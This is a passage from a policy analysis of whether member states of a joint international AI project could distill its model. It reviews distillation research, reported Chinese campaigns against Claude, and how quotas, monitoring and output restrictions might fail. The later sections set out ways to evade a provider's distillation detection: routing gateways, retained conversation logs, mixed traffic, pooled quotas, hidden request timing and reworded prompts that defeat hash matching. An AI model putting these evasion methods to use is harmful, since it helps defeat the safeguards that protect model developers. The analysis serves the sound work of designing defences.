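Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining letters apart from G are positive constants. The second term represents the student's failure to imitate the teacher perfectly. It shrinks as the student grows or sees more text. The factor G depends on how good the teacher is compared with the student:

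G = Lₜ^(−c₀) × (1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

Here L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens, and the other constants are again positive. When the teacher improves, Lₜ falls, which helps the student, but G rises because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a student learning from a teacher with a loss of 2.4 has an imitation penalty of 0.20, for a total loss of 2.60. With a better teacher, at 2.2, the penalty rises to 0.35 and the total falls to 2.55. With an even better teacher, at 2.0, the penalty rises to 0.60 and the total returns to 2.60. Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their experiments. A larger student, or one with more training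 text, can make use of a better teacher.

The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent. The teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A few students did better than weak teachers, so the teacher's loss was not a strict limit.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pre-training using equal compute. When the compute budget had to cover training the teacher, ordinary pre-training always produced the better student. When the teacher already existed, distillation produced the better student up to a budget that increased with the student's size, after which ordinary pre-training caught up. A member of a joint project would be in the second situation, because the project would already have trained the teacher and split the cost among its members.

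But the study tested distillation during pre-training, with the teacher's probabilities available for every token. At 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio in the study, a student with 12.6 billion weights needs about 250 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained around 4 billion tokens. The study also measured prediction of web text, which is only loosely related to success at particular tasks, and its largest models were far smaller than the frontier models a joint project would presumably build.

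### A smaller, surprising teacher

Developers who train on reasoning traces report a similar difficulty with very strong teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Nathan Lambert says that the teams behind OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning data, and Olmo 3, a model whose training recipe used it, had a very hard time switching to the strongest available teachers. He writes that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, so he is well placed to know, but his post gives no measurements.

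The capacity gap is one possible explanation. A long trace from a very strong model may also skip steps that a weaker student needs. Lambert suggests that open models could be easier to distill from because developers can modify and experiment with them. Hugging Face observes that the specialist teachers that developers merged into single models in 2026 are usually no bigger than the student, which partly fits the capacity gap explanation.

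For most skills, then, a member might do just as well with a teacher model it can download, and the joint project's answers would add little. They would help most in fields where every open model is weak. Lambert cites CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. A developer could get a frontier model's solutions to such problems and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. He stresses that this is only the start of a long process of filtering data and training by reinforcement learning. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, he argues, distillation accounts for a smaller part of the final result.

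### What the student already knew

The gains from R1's text were large partly because the students were already capable. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times the 4 billion in the distillation set. Training a 32-billion-weight student on that set once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by a standard estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight and token. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, some 5,000 times as many. The student needed so little further training because the Qwen developers had already pre-trained it.

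*s1* (2025) used an even smaller training set of 1,000 questions, selected from 59,000 partly for diversity. If its samples were as long as DeepSeek's, the set would contain about 5 million tokens, too few to teach a model much mathematics it did not know. A student that improves after so little training must be relying on abilities from pre-training, which is how Gudibande and colleagues had explained their own results.

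Students with different pre-training also had different strengths after training on the same text. Llama 70B, which has more than twice as many weights as Qwen 32B, scored higher on GPQA but lower on AIME. Presumably the Qwen model was already better at mathematics and the Llama model at science.

A member can start from a strong open model instead of training its own, since every student in the DeepSeek experiment was free to download. This would help less if the joint project's model were far better than the best open models. Gudibande and colleagues found imitation least effective when the gap between base model and target was large, and a project funded by several governments would aim for such a gap. Members with strong models of their own would be best able to exploit the answers.

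### From benchmarks to broad ability

CNAS supports its case against distillation partly with what it calls limited measurements by Epoch AI of publicly available distilled models. The Epoch AI essay it cites takes the scores from DeepSeek's table, so it isn't independent evidence that R1's students improved. Epoch AI adds an estimate of how much pre-training computation the distilled Qwen models saved. It estimates a severalfold saving from the GPQA scores and a saving of several orders of magnitude from the MATH scores. Epoch AI finds the size of this discrepancy suspicious and warns against relying on individual benchmarks.

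The students also came closer to R1 in math than in science. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but 69 percent of its score on GPQA. For the smallest student, the figures were 86 and 47 percent, and its actual GPQA score was only 33.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. Contest problems reward a limited number of methods that appear repeatedly in the traces. Science questions also require facts, which a small model has less room to store and which appear in the traces only if somebody asked about them.

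Epoch AI draws its evidence on broader ability from two other cases. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, come close to those models in general use but often do worse at recalling facts. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can bring a developer very close to broad frontier ability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. It would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

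DeepSeek trained the R1 students on text alone, which makes the result more relevant to a member state. A footnote in the essay incorrectly says that they learned from the teacher's token probabilities. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion-weight student needs much less storage but only slightly less compute per token.

The DeepSeek results provide little evidence about agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, because none of the four tests in the table involves such work. R1 was also a poor teacher for these tasks. It could not use search engines or calculators, and Guo and colleagues report that it improved little on software engineering, where they had done relatively little reinforcement learning. The 2026 pipelines that merge specialists include agent tasks, but they rely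 on access to the teachers' weights. It is much less clear how much a student would gain on such tasks from text alone. Epoch AI expects that a developer would still need to build practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning in them. A member hoping to copy an AI engineer from its answers would probably have to do the same.

### Training the same model twice

No one has published an experiment in which a frontier-scale model was trained twice under identical conditions, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without them. Such an experiment would directly measure how much distillation adds at the scale that matters for a joint project. According to CNAS, outside analysts cannot run it for the Chinese developers CNAS studies because they cannot get the developer's base model, private training data or distilled data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions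 of dollars.

Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern if science and programming skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to focus on skills that customers pay for.

Even someone with the money and the data would find it hard to train a comparison model that has learned nothing from a teacher, because text written by AI models is now common on the web and ordinary pre-training picks it up. Guo and colleagues say they added no synthetic data when pre-training R1's base model, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Their reinforcement-learning comparison may have the same problem, so they also ran a version of it on a model released before the first reasoning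 model appeared. A base model already trained on some of a teacher's text will show a smaller gain from further distillation.

The result might not stay valid for long. CNAS expects the benefit of using a strong model as a grader to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million. But a joint project would not face the analysts' main difficulty, since it would own the teacher and could download the same open models as its members. Before giving members access, it could train a few of those models on the teacher's answers and measure how much they improved.

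## What do the reported large-scale distillation campaigns show?

Researchers who run a distillation experiment know what text the student trained on and can test the student before and after training. Nobody has published that information about the Chinese developers whom American AI companies accuse of distilling their models. The reported campaigns are far larger than the experiments. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 800,000 samples, while Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges over three months to a single Chinese company. A company that sells access to a model can count the queries it receives, but it has to infer what a competitor gained from the answers because it can't observe the competitor's training.

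### Exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly from network addresses and details attached to the requests. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress and saw the company move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This suggests MiniMax wanted the newest abilities, although ordinary customers also switch to better models.

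Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which followed in September, covers more companies and gives much larger numbers. All the counts in the table are lower bounds.

| Developer and its models | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
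| MiniMax | 13 million | none | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The two sets of counts don't show how fast the practice grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. In June, Anthropic had also attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba for a period that overlaps with the one in the table. That figure appears in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead in AI. Even so, SCSP warns that Anthropic's counts are allegations without independent verification.

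The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data the companies obtained, because they used Claude for several purposes. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean text it had already collected, but also to judge answers and write tasks. Xiaomi ran its users' earlier conversations through Claude to produce material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Alibaba collected reasoning that Claude had written out and, according to Anthropic, used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also used Claude to help build its training software and reinforcement learning environments.

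Traffic counts don't include answers that a developer gets secondhand. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Chinese training data could therefore contain more or less of Claude's text than one would estimate from the number of exchanges.

The traffic does show that these companies valued Claude's answers. They could download strong open models for free, yet they worked to obtain Claude's output and risked American sanctions. The traffic also shows that a developer can collect an enormous number of answers from a provider that is trying to prevent it.

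A member of a joint project would face fewer obstacles, since it could query under its own name. This is an inference from companies that had no right of access, but it seems fairly safe for the volume of queries. A government laboratory that asked the project's model to clean data or write training software would be using it much as the project intended. Help with software could improve the laboratory's own models even if the laboratory never trained them on the project model's answers.

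### Anthropic's interest, and other companies' accounts

Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and campaigns for export controls on advanced chips. In its February statement, it argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that the controls have failed. The statement does not measure how much those abilities contributed. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is the closest any of its reports comes to a measurement, but it gives no scores and doesn't identify the models, so outsiders cannot check it.

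OpenAI has made similar accusations since early 2025. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek, around the release of R1, of taking reasoning traces that OpenAI's models normally keep hidden. He thinks fear of distillation is also the likely reason Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. According to Anthropic, Google published its own account of adversarial distillation in 2026.

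Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that these companies share a commercial motive, since they have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and don't want a competitor to copy the results and release them for anyone to use. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used several other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

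### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the US government made its own accusation in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these developers have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

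The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They base this on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but a campaign's size is weak evidence of its importance. A developer can use millions of requests to clean data, a job that Interconnects says many different models could do. In the experiments with R1's text, by contrast, student models improved a great deal after training on fewer than a million samples.

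The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models from which it says DeepSeek distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and another is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025, and every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list came out after R1. The only listed models that clearly came out before R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Neither reasons at length before answering, so they would have been odd choices for training a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate at the time, isn't on the list.

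DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant a later version of V3, but their entry on DeepSeek doesn't say so. DeepSeek may still have distilled the listed models, but the errors make the list poor evidence about how it built the original R1, the model that made the company famous. The entry on Moonshot has smaller oddities, such as the inclusion of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and run.

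### Evidence from Chinese documents

Reuters examined what Chinese developers had written themselves. Its review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This evidence doesn't depend on an American company's interpretation of its own traffic, and much of it describes the distillation work in detail.

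In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They then trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organize such work.

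These projects show that distilling American models is common in China and that researchers do it openly. They are much weaker evidence about the companies' best models, since a paper on a smaller Qwen model doesn't show how the flagship was made. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation for use in manufacturing, but Reuters found no document in which they told companies to distill American models.

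A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can reuse the result of one expensive query. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and the Chinese team keeps the solution and trains on it. A joint project member with few chips of its own would have the same incentive.

### Chinese responses

The Chinese government has called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as a common technique in the industry, according to an Associated Press report cited in Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Tom's Hardware reports that China also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese development.

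In private, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters about a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu. They made no concrete commitments. Their position is about which kinds of distillation are legitimate, and it is compatible with much of what Anthropic says happened. Chinese companies have reason to be careful in public, since the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over covert distillation that same month. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the research papers.

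### How much did the answers help?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of the three sources, and both sides have obvious reasons to prefer their own account.

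In Interconnects, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He thought the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns were large enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully, but he wouldn't call distillation crucial to those companies' abilities. One reason is that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which the student model has to do itself, so text from Claude cannot replace them.

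He also sees distillation as a way around a shortage of chips. A developer that pays to use another company's model to write and filter training data is in effect renting that company's computers, which is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors. In the same way, a member state could use the joint project's data centers to do work for its national laboratory.

Lambert's team used large amounts of synthetic data for Olmo 3, so restrictions on distillation could make his own work harder. His assessment of DeepSeek is also based on the February figures. The September report attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to the company in two weeks. Some of those were customers' requests, so DeepSeek's training data may have grown by a smaller factor, but the campaign no longer looks like a small experiment.

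Some Chinese models' outputs identify the model as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. This is good evidence about what the training data contained, but it doesn't show that the data made the models more capable. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT, for example, copied its style without most of its knowledge.

SCSP acknowledges that test scores don't show how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. Its chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index shows the American lead growing from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, while the campaigns described by the agencies were under way. American models were also improving, so distillation may still have kept the gap from growing further.

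### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies and Lambert disagree most directly about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026. In the advisory, the agencies state that Moonshot trained K3 on "significant" data extracted from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Lambert writes that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher for K3, although it could help later models. He adds that Fable 5 is too expensive for Chinese developers to use as a grader in reinforcement learning.

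Anthropic's September report does not support what the agencies said. It says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. Its account of Moonshot mentions no Fable data. Only one misuse case in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made this less productive.

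Anthropic had strong reason to announce that a Chinese competitor had copied its best public model, so the omission is evidence against the agencies' claim, though not decisive. The agencies may hold intelligence they did not publish, and Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from somebody else. Moonshot may also have used some Fable data late in K3's training and gained little from it. The agencies' claim is about which data Moonshot used, while Lambert's is about how much the data helped. Settling how much it helped would require a version of K3 trained without that data, and only Moonshot could produce one.

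### After access tightened

Another way to find out how much a teacher model contributes is to remove it, and something like this happened in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new safeguards reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that the reduction was in reasoning tokens and says that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

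The estimate can only cover extraction that Anthropic recognizes, and it would also count a distiller's move to another provider as a success. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defenses. It also said it had turned away significant revenue from distillers, which makes the claim of a real reduction somewhat more believable.

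Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This is the most direct evidence so far that a leading Chinese developer depended on American models' answers, since losing those answers should not have delayed the model if they had contributed nothing.

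But this comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that same week. Training a much larger model can run late for many reasons. On 19 November, a new US rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The source said the rule could push the launch into 2027.

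According to the report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast is also about access to chips, and it doesn't show how much Moonshot depended on distillation.

After OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to Reuters reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot evidently still valued American models' answers and could replace one teacher model with another. A member cut off from a joint project could likewise turn to commercial models if they were about as good as the project's, but it would have no comparable substitute if the project's model were far ahead.

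## Could rate limits or monitoring stop a member state?

The joint project could cap the number of tokens each member uses, or monitor members' queries for signs that somebody is collecting training data. AI companies already do both. Chinese distillers got around usage limits by spreading requests over pools of premium accounts, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, a Help Net Security news report on the American agencies' September advisory. A member state would have only one or a few known accounts, so a cap should be harder for it to evade. But a cap would also limit a government's ordinary work, which can use an enormous amount of text.

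### A million officials

Two estimates show how much text distillers have used. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts DeepSeek's fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens, by multiplying 800,000 samples by an assumed average of 8,000 tokens. The samples actually came to around 4 billion tokens, so the estimate makes a cap look more effective than it would be. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated that the roughly 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and Anthropic has not published the true average.

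Suppose a member gives a million officials access to the joint project's model, and each uses 20,000 tokens a day. This is modest for a reasoning model, since R1 wrote almost 9,000 tokens for a typical contest problem. The officials' ordinary work would then use 20 billion tokens a day, reaching 6.4 billion tokens in a little under eight hours and 150 to 400 billion in 7.5 to 20 days.

The price of the tokens would not stop a government. Epoch AI notes that in early 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1. At that price, 6.4 billion tokens would cost $384,000 and 400 billion would cost $24 million.

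A cap of 10 million tokens a day would have much more effect. The member would need 640 days to collect 6.4 billion tokens, and between 41 and 110 years to match the exchanges with Claude. But the cap would also allow only 500 officials to use 20,000 tokens each per day. The table shows the effects of looser caps. Its last column gives the time needed to collect 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each.

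| National cap per day | Officials served | Time to 6.4 billion tokens | Time to 150–400 billion tokens | Time to 1,000 long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 500 | 640 days | 41 to 110 years | 1 day |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 64 days | 4 to 11 years | 2.4 hours |
| 1 billion | 50,000 | 6.4 days | 150 to 400 days | 14 minutes |
| 20 billion | 1 million | 7.7 hours | 7.5 to 20 days | 43 seconds |

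In every row, the number of officials multiplied by the days needed for 6.4 billion tokens is the same:

officials × days = 6.4 billion / 20,000 = 320,000.

The project can therefore choose how many officials to serve or how long the collection takes, but not both. To keep a member below 6.4 billion tokens for five years, it could serve only about 175 of that member's officials.

It is even harder to stop a member from collecting a small, well-chosen training set. In the *s1* experiment, a thousand examples were enough to improve the student. If each were 10,000 tokens long, a member could collect that many in one day under the strictest cap in the table. Even a cap that served only five officials would let a member collect them in 100 days. A useful fine-tuning set for a whole model is larger. Interconnects puts Olmo 3's at 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a developer could reasonably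 use ten times as many. A member would need five and a half years to collect 20 billion tokens under the strictest cap, while the million officials would use that many in a day.

Caps work best against methods that query the teacher constantly, such as grading. Epoch AI estimates that R1's first round of reinforcement learning produced about 2 trillion tokens in roughly 500 million attempts, though it had to guess the batch size. If a member wanted the joint project's model to grade every attempt in a similar run, submitting all that text under a cap of 10 million tokens a day would take more than 500 years. But the cap would have to count the text a member sends as well as the text it receives. If it counted only output and each verdict were five tokens long, the member could finish in about nine months.

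The delay has some value. After a member had collected answers for 640 days, the oldest answers would come from an outdated model, and the project could have trained a better one.

Members could also pool their quotas. If nine founders each had 10 million tokens a day, they could ask different questions, share the answers and collect 6.4 billion tokens in 71 days. MacAskill's draft treaty would not forbid this. A member might also gather answers from companies on its territory that buy access separately. To prevent such pooling, the project would need to restrict who may share answers with whom, as well as cap each account. If quotas were proportional to equity, the largest would go to the United States, which is also the best equipped to distill the model.

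### Running out of questions

A token count doesn't show what a distiller asks. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) separates two limits that earlier research treated as one. The query budget is the total number of calls a distiller can make to the teacher, and the data budget is the number of different prompts it has. Quotas and rate limits restrict only the query budget. The distiller filters answers and trains the student on its own computers, so the paper doesn't count this work against either budget.

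A distiller with more queries than prompts can repeat questions, for example when the first answer was wrong. Libon and colleagues tested this with 5,231 school-level math problems. Repeated queries helped the student a great deal when the teacher used a defense that alters its answers to spoil them for training, but made almost no difference when the teacher answered normally. The experiment was small and the problems were easy, but it suggests that a larger quota would help little once a distiller has run out of good questions.

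Libon and colleagues note that writing suitable prompts at scale is costly, and Anthropic says that some of the distillation campaigns against Claude were meant to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A member state would have a much better supply of prompts than a commercial distiller. Its tax lawyers, hospital doctors and military engineers meet new problems every day, many of which appear in no public dataset. They would put their questions to the model as part of their jobs, so the state would get a large amount of data for distillation at no extra cost.

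A member with more questions than its quota allows has to choose which ones to send. It could do this with a gateway, a server that receives every request from its officials, answers the easy ones with an open-weight model on the government's own machines, and passes the difficult ones to the joint project's model. CNAS describes commercial services that already send each query to whichever model offers the best price or performance. A tight quota would encourage a member to set up such a gateway even if it had no plan to distill. The member would then use almost all of its quota on hard questions, which are also the most useful for training.

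### Conversation logs

A member might not need to send any queries just for distillation. The gateway could keep a copy of every question and answer, and many governments must keep official records anyway. A national laboratory could train a model on the stored conversations a year later. Until then, the member's queries would be the same as those of a member that never trained on its logs, so the project could not tell the two apart by analyzing traffic.

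It is uncertain how useful such logs would be, and the evidence is indirect. Anthropic says Moonshot kept some of its customers' exchanges with Claude for training, which, if true, means a leading developer thought ordinary conversations were worth having. But the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT, also trained largely on users' conversations, gained little from them beyond style. Officials' logs would contain a lot of letters, summaries and meeting notes, which would probably do little to improve a strong open model.

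The member could discard most of this text. If 1 percent of what the million officials generated consisted of worked solutions to difficult technical problems, the logs would gain 200 million useful tokens a day and reach 6.4 billion in 32 days. The logs would also record what officials did with the answers, which in effect grades them. For example, an engineer might reply that the code crashed, or stop asking because it worked.

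Requiring members to delete their logs would help only partly, because the most valuable text would survive in the reports, legal drafts and software that officials used it to produce.

### What providers look for

Many of the signs AI companies rely on were developed to find customers who hide. CNAS groups the signs by prompt content, sender, network origin and customer behavior over time. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and it traced some accounts to individual researchers through details attached to their requests. Identifying account holders this way would tell the joint project little about a member, since the project would already know who the customer was.

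Other signs are patterns of use, and a government's legitimate use would show many of them. Help Net Security reports that the American agencies recommend watching for single subscriptions with the throughput of a large company, but every government gateway would have at least that much. Another sign is use around the clock with no idle periods, which would also be normal for a gateway that served embassies in every time zone and processed tax returns overnight.

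Repetition is more revealing when it comes from many supposedly unrelated accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. But a national statistics office might reasonably put the same instruction at the top of every request its staff send.

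A narrow focus is probably the best remaining sign of distillation. If half of a country's queries were about competition mathematics, the project would be right to ask why. But an agency that approves medicines or designs ciphers also has a narrow focus. CNAS reports that resellers of unauthorized access mix distillation queries with ordinary coding, translation and drafting, and that companies then cannot reliably distinguish the traffic from normal use. A government gateway would mix its users' queries in the same way, even if no one was trying to hide anything.

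Some prompts have fewer innocent explanations than others. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, and Anthropic now runs software that looks for such requests. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, a post by AI policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman, also suggests looking for prompts that produce pairs of ranked answers and for large data-cleaning jobs. These checks would catch a careless member state, but they would also flag a procurement office that scores bids against a list of criteria or a national archive that cleans up scanned documents.

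False alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose the million officials make 10 million requests a day and a detector wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, which gives 10,000 false alarms a day. If a national laboratory adds 1,000 distillation prompts a day and the detector catches 90 percent of them, only about one alarm in twelve is real. The extra 900 alarms a day would stand out if the usual number were steady, but a ministry that started using a new tool could easily cause a change of the same size.

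### Secret prompts

Somebody usually has to read the prompt to investigate an alarm, and governments would have strong reasons to prevent this. Many of the data centers would be on other members' territory, so a foreign ministry that asked the model for help with a trade negotiation could reveal its position to the other side.

Commercial customers already demand secrecy. Companies can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider. CNAS warns that this commitment may prevent developers from seeing many signs of distillation. Amazon can still see the traffic, but a member state might want a stronger guarantee, such as sealed hardware that decrypts prompts only inside the chip. Nobody at the joint project could then read the prompts.

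The project would still see how many tokens went in and out, and when. A quota needs only the token count, so it would work even if the prompts were completely secret, but most monitoring would not. The gateway could also hide the timing by holding requests in a queue and sending them at a steady rate.

Members might accept a program inside the sealed hardware that checks each prompt and flags suspicious ones without revealing their contents. They could inspect the program's code beforehand. But the project would receive thousands of alarms it could not investigate. If members had to open every flagged prompt to inspectors, false alarms would regularly expose some of their secrets, and officials could never know in advance which requests would stay private.

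CNAS proposes a different method for sharing information among companies, which a joint project could adapt. Each company would hash suspicious prompts, turning each one into a short fingerprint that can be compared with others without revealing the text. Matching fingerprints would show that the same prompt had appeared at several companies. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so a distiller could avoid a match by varying the wording. Fingerprints that also match similar texts solve this problem, but they reveal more about the prompts.

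### A customer with a known address

In other respects, the joint project would be in a better position than Anthropic. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. This helps explain why Lambert, in Interconnects, thought it almost impossible to restrict distillation completely when access is spread over so many routes. A member state that lost its access couldn't return as a new customer. Wildeford and Bearman recommend checking the identity of anyone who buys access in large volumes, and the project would have checked its members' identities before their first query.

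The project could also see a member's total use. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that Chinese companies deliberately divide their requests among providers to avoid detection at any single point. If the joint project were the only supplier of its model, a member could not divide its requests like this.

Because the project knows its customers, it could give each agency its own account and compare the agency's use with its number of staff. A research institute with 3,000 employees that used 2 billion tokens a day would average about 670,000 per person, and the project could ask for an explanation without reading any prompts. This check will become less informative as officials hand more work to AI agents, because one person can run many agents. It also has trouble detecting distillation hidden in a large total. The biggest campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's, averaged about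 1.6 million exchanges a day, and the million officials in the example make six times as many requests.

Wildeford and Bearman argue that the companies behind the campaigns went ahead because they expected to lose very little compared with what they would gain. A member state could lose its place in the project, which might deter it even if detection were fairly unlikely. That deterrent is weaker against training on logs, because the queries that fill them are lawful and the training happens where the project cannot see it.

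The project could hold members somewhat accountable without proving that anyone had distilled its model. It could start every member on a small quota and raise it only for agencies that explain why they need more tokens. A government could keep its reasons secret but would stay on the small quota. This rule would restrict intelligence and defense agencies most, because their work is the most secret, and they may also have the strongest reasons to want a copy of the model.

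## Does restricting what the model returns prevent distillation?

Besides using quotas and monitoring, the joint project could return less information with each answer, or alter the text so that it remains useful to readers but is poor training data for a student model. Researchers have tested several such restrictions, always against a simulated outside customer. A member state would have more queries, more questions to ask and more influence over the interface than that customer, so the results probably overstate how well the restrictions would work against a member state.

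### Hiding token probabilities

An interface can return probabilities for every token, for only the most likely ones, or for none. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers used to return these probabilities but later restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

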